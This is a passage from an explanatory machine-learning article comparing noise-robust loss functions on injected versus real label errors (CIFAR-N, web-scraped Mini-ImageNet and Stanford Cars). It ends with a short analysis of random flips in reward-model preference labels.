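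They then trained with MAE again, starting from the weights that cross-entropy had reached after 500 epochs. This time the network overfitted, and it reached a lower training loss than the MAE network that started from random weights. The theorem is about the classifier with the lowest expected loss, but on this training set the networks with lower MAE had memorised the wrong labels. The MAE network that started from random weights had good test accuracy because its training never reached such a low loss.

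Olmin and Lindsten conclude that the randomly started networks must have been stuck in local minima, points where every small change to the weights raises the loss. The networks may instead have been on a plateau, since MAE's gradient is almost zero for labels to which the network assigns a low probability. Either way, the resistance to noise depended on the starting weights, which are not part of the theorem.

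### Separating robustness from slow learning

If MAE is robust because it barely responds to some labels, it is worth checking whether a network trained with a given loss has avoided fitting the noise or just learned very little. Overall training accuracy can't distinguish the two. At 80% noise, a perfect classifier matches only 20% of the training labels, so low training accuracy may be desirable. After five epochs at this noise rate, Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST network matched only 20.0% of its training labels but already classified most mislabelled images correctly.

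Researchers who inject the noise know which labels are wrong, so they can measure accuracy separately on correctly labelled and mislabelled training images. Liu and colleagues tracked both groups through training, and the results fall into three patterns.

| Outcome | Correctly labelled images: network gives the label | Mislabelled images: network gives the wrong label | Mislabelled images: network gives the true class |
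|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and resisted the noise | usually | rarely | usually |
| Memorised | usually | usually | rarely |
| Underfitted | rarely | rarely | rarely |

SCE's 22.43% on CIFAR-10 could reflect either memorisation or underfitting, and these counts would show which. They would also identify networks in between. At 80% noise on MNIST, Baygorrea and Gomes found that the network gave 36% of the mislabelled images neither their true digit nor their wrong label around epoch 16, but only 3% by epoch 200.

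The count of memorised labels needs a correction under asymmetric noise. With 40% pair flips, Baygorrea and Gomes's network at first mistook many digits for their neighbours, whether or not those particular images were mislabelled. It therefore matched about 19% of the wrong labels without memorising any. If $M$ is the share of wrong labels the network reproduces and $M_0$ is the share expected from such general confusion, the corrected figure is

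$$\frac{M-M_0}{1-M_0}$$

The network appeared to have memorised a tenth of the wrong labels after 1.8 epochs without the correction, and after roughly seven to ten epochs with it.

Learning curves show when memorisation happens. *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (2021) plotted the share of memorised labels over ten runs with cross-entropy. The share rose sharply after the learning rate dropped at epoch 75, which fits the suspicion that low learning rates help networks memorise. A loss can therefore look robust if the run ends just before such a drop.

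The margins of correctly labelled and mislabelled images are much better evidence of whether a loss resists label noise than a test score is. Ou and Zhang plotted these margins on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. With cross-entropy, the margins of the mislabelled images kept rising as the network moved towards accepting their wrong labels. Those margins fell with more robust losses, so the network was unlearning the wrong labels.

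Their ratio of the average weight on correct labels to the average weight on wrong ones is less reliable by itself. In their harder test with symmetric noise, AGCE had a higher ratio than SCE (1.83 versus 1.51) but lost more accuracy compared with clean labels (41 points versus 27). AGCE was the weakest of the six losses on clean labels, so underfitting may have added to its drop.

The other useful check is to train for longer. If accuracy on the correctly labelled images is still climbing when a run ends, the loss is slow to train with. If the share of memorised labels is still climbing, the loss has only delayed memorisation, as MAE did in Ou and Zhang's extended runs on MNIST.

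### Are extreme noise rates worth testing?

There is a reasonable case for testing losses at 60 or 80 percent noise. Most losses score within three points of each other on clean CIFAR-10, and heavy noise spreads those scores out. It is also a harder test of whether a loss prevents memorisation, as it is supposed to, because at 80% noise a network that memorises even slowly has 40,000 wrong labels to memorise.

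However, heavy noise also makes results vary more between runs. The table uses Lemire Paquin and colleagues' results for nine losses and omits MAE because it barely learns CIFAR-100.

| Symmetric noise | CIFAR-10: best minus worst | CIFAR-10: average standard deviation between runs | CIFAR-100: best minus worst | CIFAR-100: average standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 0.11 | 15.9 | 0.33 |
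| 40% | 18.5 | 0.20 | 18.2 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 29.9 | 0.33 | 27.4 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 39.7 | 1.87 | 19.9 | 0.50 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between the best and worst loss is about 90 times the typical variation between runs at 40 and 60% noise, but only 21 times at 80%. The top three losses at 80% are within about a point of each other, too close to rank from three runs. On CIFAR-100, the gap shrinks between 60 and 80% noise because every loss performs badly at 80%.

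Tests at 40% and 60% noise are better for comparing losses and closer to the conditions most users face. An 80% test is more useful for studying how memorisation happens, if researchers count the memorised labels. Researchers shouldn't use it to eliminate losses, because SCE failed badly at 80% on CIFAR-10 but was the second-best loss at 40%.

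## Do results with injected errors predict results with real ones?

Results with injected errors only partly predict results with real ones. Robust losses rank in much the same order on human labelling errors as on injected ones, but their lead over cross-entropy is smaller, by more than half on CIFAR-100. Real errors also affect training differently, as two research groups showed by comparing them with injected errors. One group used mislabelled pictures from web searches, and the other used labels from paid workers.

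### Wrong pictures from the web

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) wanted to vary the rate of real errors as freely as researchers vary symmetric noise. They searched Google for pictures of the 100 classes in Mini-ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, and the 196 car models in the Stanford Cars dataset. Three to five workers checked each picture's label, and about 67,000 of the 212,588 labels were wrong.

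Jiang and colleagues made a training set with 40% web noise by replacing 40% of the original pictures in each class with web pictures wrongly labelled as that class. They did this at ten noise rates from 0 to 80%, and made matching sets with symmetric noise in which every new label was wrong.

Unlike symmetric noise, which changes a picture's label, this method keeps the label and replaces the picture. The new picture often belongs to none of the classes. For example, the wrong pictures for "ladybug" include flies and other insects that aren't in Mini-ImageNet.

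The table gives the accuracy of Inception-ResNet-v2, a large network, trained with ordinary cross-entropy at a 60% noise rate. The pretrained version was first trained on ImageNet.

| 60% noise | Symmetric, best | Symmetric, last | Web, best | Web, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 44.6 | 26.0 | 57.6 | 49.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | 80.5 | 40.9 | 78.6 | 70.3 |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 9.1 | 6.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
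| Stanford Cars, pretrained | 47.5 | 32.8 | 73.2 | 71.4 |

The most striking gap, between 9% and 66%, came from training on cars from scratch. Both training sets had about 17 correctly labelled photographs per car model, so the mislabelled ones must account for the difference. A fly labelled "ladybug" does little damage if the test set has no flies, but under symmetric noise every mislabelled picture shows a class that is in the test set. Rolnick and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when they added CIFAR-100 pictures to CIFAR-10.

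Web photographs might also look different from the original ones, which would help a network tell them apart. To check, Jiang and colleagues built training sets entirely from web photographs, some labeled correctly and some incorrectly. Final accuracy varied no more across the ten noise rates than it had before.

However, whether web noise is milder than synthetic noise can depend on when training stops. For the pretrained network on Mini-ImageNet, web noise led to a lower best accuracy than synthetic noise but a much higher accuracy at the end of training. That network had already seen the same 100 classes with correct labels, so its best scores are weak evidence of how well a network learns from wrong ones.

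### Does early stopping help with web noise?

Accuracy usually fell less after its peak with web noise than with symmetric noise. Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks may not learn general patterns first when the errors come from the web, in which case early stopping would help less.

The first half of that argument is doubtful. A fall in test accuracy measures the harm from memorisation, not the order in which the network fits correct and wrong labels. Memorising a fly as a ladybug may be harmless. When the network trained from scratch on Stanford Cars, a 40% rate of *symmetric* noise also lowered accuracy only from 40.4% to 37.2%. Counting the memorised labels separately would settle the question.

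The benefit of early stopping depends on the dataset. It would have gained almost nothing on the cars dataset with web noise, but it would have gained 9.8 points on Mini-ImageNet with 40% web noise when the network was trained from scratch.

Jiang and Yang (2020), in *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels*, recommend starting from a good pretrained network. They fine-tuned seven architectures on web noise and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy did better, with a correlation of 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars. They found no such relation when they trained the same architectures from scratch.

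### An advantage that mostly vanished

Jiang and colleagues tested several defences against label noise, but not MAE, GCE or any similar loss. One was their own method, MentorMix, which uses MentorNet to find pictures with probably correct labels and then blends these into the others with mixup.

With networks trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet, MentorMix beat ordinary training by 16.3 points at 50% injected symmetric noise, but by only 2.4 points at 50% real web noise. Averaged over all noise rates, MentorNet alone ranked second of seven methods with symmetric noise and fifth with web noise. These comparisons use each method's best accuracy on clean test images, with settings tuned separately at each noise rate, so a user with only noisy labels might gain even less.

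At high noise rates, web noise was harder for MentorMix than symmetric noise. At a rate of 80%, MentorMix reached 59.9% accuracy with symmetric noise and 50.2% with web noise, though the symmetric training set was also a fifth larger. A likely reason is that web noise includes pictures that belong to none of the classes, such as an unlisted insect, and so have no correct label to recover. A method can still learn from a mislabelled picture of a known class if it can work out which class the picture shows.

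### Human labels for CIFAR

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR training images. The resulting datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, keep the original test sets. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, which allows several sets of labels.

| Label set | Which label it uses | Labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
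| CIFAR-10N aggregate | the majority answer | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10N random 1, 2 and 3 | one worker's answer | 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10N worst | a wrong answer, if any worker gave one | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100N | the only worker's answer | 40.2% |

The "worst" set therefore contains real errors at an artificial rate. Its noise rate is more than twice that of a typical worker's labels.

Errors cluster on particular images, though less than one might expect. 40% of images have at least one wrong label, compared with the 44% or so expected if the three workers had made mistakes independently. In one of the ten batches, the errors overlapped no more than chance would predict, so some real errors are close to random. Wei and colleagues suspect that more of the workers on that batch deliberately gave careless answers.

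The workers confused some classes far more than others. In CIFAR-10N, they often mixed up trucks and automobiles, and they chose "horse" more often than "deer". In CIFAR-100N, they labelled about a fifth of snakes as worms or the reverse. The label "man" appears at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times, although each class has 500 images.

The usual asymmetric noise for CIFAR-100 is a poor imitation of this. It moves labels only within groups of five similar classes, whereas nearly two-thirds of the human errors crossed into another group. (Wei and colleagues regrouped a few of the classes.)

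To test whether errors depend on the image as well as the class, one study sorted the images of each class into five clusters by appearance and compared how workers labelled each cluster. It then generated random errors with the same transition matrix as the workers' labels. Unlike the random errors, the human errors were spread unevenly over the clusters. The difference was statistically significant for nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and for about half of the CIFAR-100 classes. CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, so the test could easily have missed a difference in some of its classes.

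### Same matrix, different result

Wei and colleagues then trained a ResNet-34 on human labels and on labels with random errors drawn from the same matrix, five times for each method. The noise rate and the pairs of confused classes are the same in both cases, so any difference between the two results must come from which images have wrong labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10 "worst", human | CIFAR-10 "worst", random | CIFAR-100N, human | CIFAR-100N, random |
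|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.69 | 86.69 | 55.50 | 56.70 |
| GCE | 80.66 | 87.12 | 56.73 | 57.17 |
| Forward correction | 79.79 | 86.87 | 57.01 | 56.87 |
| Co-teaching | 83.83 | 85.74 | 60.37 | 59.63 |
| Early-learning regularization | 83.58 | 81.94 | 58.94 | 59.99 |
| DivideMix | 92.56 | 93.55 | 71.13 | 71.78 |

On the "worst" labels, cross-entropy scored nine points lower with human errors than with random ones. GCE's lead over cross-entropy grew from 0.4 points with random errors to 3.0 with human ones, so the random errors understated the benefit of a robust loss here.

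Eighteen methods appear in both sets of results. The correlation between their rankings with human and random errors is 0.92 on CIFAR-100 but about zero on the "worst" CIFAR-10 labels. On CIFAR-10, Co-teaching rises from 14th with random errors to 4th with human ones, while GCE falls from 3rd to 13th and forward correction from 5th to 16th. Thirteen of the methods are within two points of each other under random errors, so small changes in score could reorder them. But forward correction's fall makes sense, because the method assumes that every image in a class has the same chance of each error.

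Networks also learned human errors more readily than random ones. Wei and colleagues counted the training images on which a network was over 95% confident in a wrong answer, and found more with human errors than with random errors.

### Errors that a network can learn as a rule

Jiang and Yang give an example of why this happens. People confuse a Honda Civic with a Honda Accord more often in photographs taken from the side than from the front. A network can learn to label side views of Civics as Accords, just as it learns any other pattern, and it will apply this rule to new photographs.

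To illustrate the effect on a loss function with invented numbers, suppose that half the deer look like horses, and workers label 70% of those as horses but 10% of the rest. Only 40% of all deer would then be mislabeled, but "horse" would be the most likely label for the half that look like horses.

With unlimited data, both cross-entropy and MAE would lead to the wrong answer on that half. The guarantee for symmetric losses doesn't apply, because it requires the true label to be the most likely one for each image, not just for the class as a whole. Early stopping probably won't help much either, since the mistake is the kind of general pattern that networks learn early.

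In CIFAR-100N, the workers' most common label for pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong, so these classes fail even the weaker condition, which applies to a class as a whole.

Other "errors" are reasonable answers. Some CIFAR-100 photographs show a man holding a flatfish. Their official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man". Wei and colleagues count "man" as noise, and a network that gives that answer on a test image is marked wrong.

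### Do the loss rankings carry over?

*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* tests fifteen losses on injected and human label errors, using the same networks for both. The table compares the ranking of the losses on human labels (the "worst" set for CIFAR-10) with five other rankings from the same paper. With fifteen losses, a correlation below about 0.5 could be due to chance.

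| Correlation with the ranking on human labels | No added noise | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric | 40% instance-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

In these results, the ranking of losses under injected noise predicts their ranking under real errors well, and on CIFAR-100 far better than clean accuracy does. But much of the agreement comes from large differences between types of loss. Most of the combined losses are near the top, and cross-entropy and plain NCE are near the bottom. The top nine losses on the "worst" labels are within 2.5 points of each other, and their order is less stable. For example, the active negative loss built on focal loss is third at 40% symmetric noise and seventh on the human labels.

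The size of the advantage carries over much less well. This table shows how many points three of the losses gained over cross-entropy.

| Lead over cross-entropy | 40% symmetric | 40% instance-dependent | Human, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, GCE | 24.2 | 22.0 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10, NCE + AGCE | 28.0 | 27.3 | 18.2 |
| CIFAR-10, active negative loss | 29.0 | 28.2 | 18.4 |
| CIFAR-100, GCE | 17.5 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
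| CIFAR-100, NCE + AGCE | 19.5 | 16.6 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100, active negative loss | 21.8 | 19.3 | 7.1 |

On CIFAR-100, GCE appears to improve on cross-entropy by a large margin under symmetric noise but only marginally on human labels. The robust losses' leads shrink because cross-entropy does better on the human labels than under symmetric noise, while the robust losses do worse.

At a 40% rate, this paper's instance-dependent noise gives almost the same results as symmetric noise. Making errors depend on the image is evidently not enough to make them resemble human errors.

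### The baseline problem again

The human labels are public and fixed, so every paper trains on exactly the same errors. Cross-entropy scores still disagree.

| Cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 92.92 | 77.69 | 76.70 | 55.50 |
| *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions* | 90.44 | 61.82 | 71.44 | 49.68 |

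On CIFAR-100, nearly all of the difference is already present with clean labels, but on CIFAR-10 it grows from 2.5 points to 15.9. Wei and colleagues used a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, whereas the network in the 2026 paper had eight layers, but the choice of checkpoint may matter more. Wei and colleagues don't say whether they report the best accuracy during training or the accuracy at the end. Their 86.69% for cross-entropy with 40% random errors looks more like a best score, because final accuracy was far lower in Chen and colleagues' experiments at 40% symmetric noise.

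As a result, GCE's lead over cross-entropy on the same "worst" labels is 3.0 points in one paper and 13.5 in the other.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues also tested six losses on these labels, but left out cross-entropy. Their α-MAE came first on every label set, with 81.28% on the "worst" labels and 59.41% on CIFAR-100N. Its lead over cross-entropy on the "worst" labels can be 3.6 or 19.5 points, depending on which other paper supplies the cross-entropy result.

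Encouragingly, tuning on injected errors was at least good enough for α-MAE to stay ahead of the other five losses. They had tuned every loss on 80% symmetric noise and reused those settings unchanged.

Injected errors predicted results less well for SGCE, which ranked second of the six losses at 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10 but fifth on the "worst" labels. The unhinged loss fell from fourth to last. Both losses give considerable weight to labels that the network already predicts confidently, which helps when wrong labels are scattered but could reinforce a systematic mistake.

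The choice of loss seems to matter less on a large real dataset with a pretrained network. On Clothing1M, a million web photographs of clothes in 14 categories, *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions* reports 67.95% for cross-entropy and 69.97% for the best loss. Which loss does better can also change between papers. On the 50-class version of WebVision, GCE scores 4.4 points higher than cross-entropy in the same paper but 1.8 points lower in the one by Lemire Paquin and colleagues.

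### Random flips in language-model training

Language models also learn from unreliable labels. Yuan and colleagues injected symmetric, asymmetric and instance-dependent errors into text-classification data, and also used three datasets with real errors. Among other steps, their method uses GPT-4o to relabel suspicious examples and applies a robust loss only to those. However, it deals with class labels, while much of language model training relies on preferences or rewards.

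A preference label records which of two answers a rater liked better. A reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and its usual loss is cross-entropy with two classes:

$$L = -\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

Flipping a share $\eta$ of the preferences at random is therefore symmetric noise with $C=2$. If raters prefer answer A with probability $p$, A wins in the flipped data with probability

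$$\eta+(1-2\eta)\,p$$

Randomly flipping 20% of preference labels turns a preference of 0.90 into 0.74. The better answer still gets the higher score as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, so with enough data even the ordinary loss ranks the answers correctly. Similarly, randomly flipping a fraction $\eta$ of right-or-wrong rewards, again fewer than half, shrinks the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to $1-2\eta$ but doesn't reverse it. A robust loss could still help by limiting memorisation when data are scarce.

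That follows from arithmetic, not from an experiment, and it applies only to random flips. Human raters and weaker models make systematic errors. If a rater chooses the longer answer whenever both are hard to check, a reward model can learn to reward length, and more data from the same rater will reinforce that rule. Random flips have no such pattern, so a model trained with a loss that withstands them might still learn the rater's bias.
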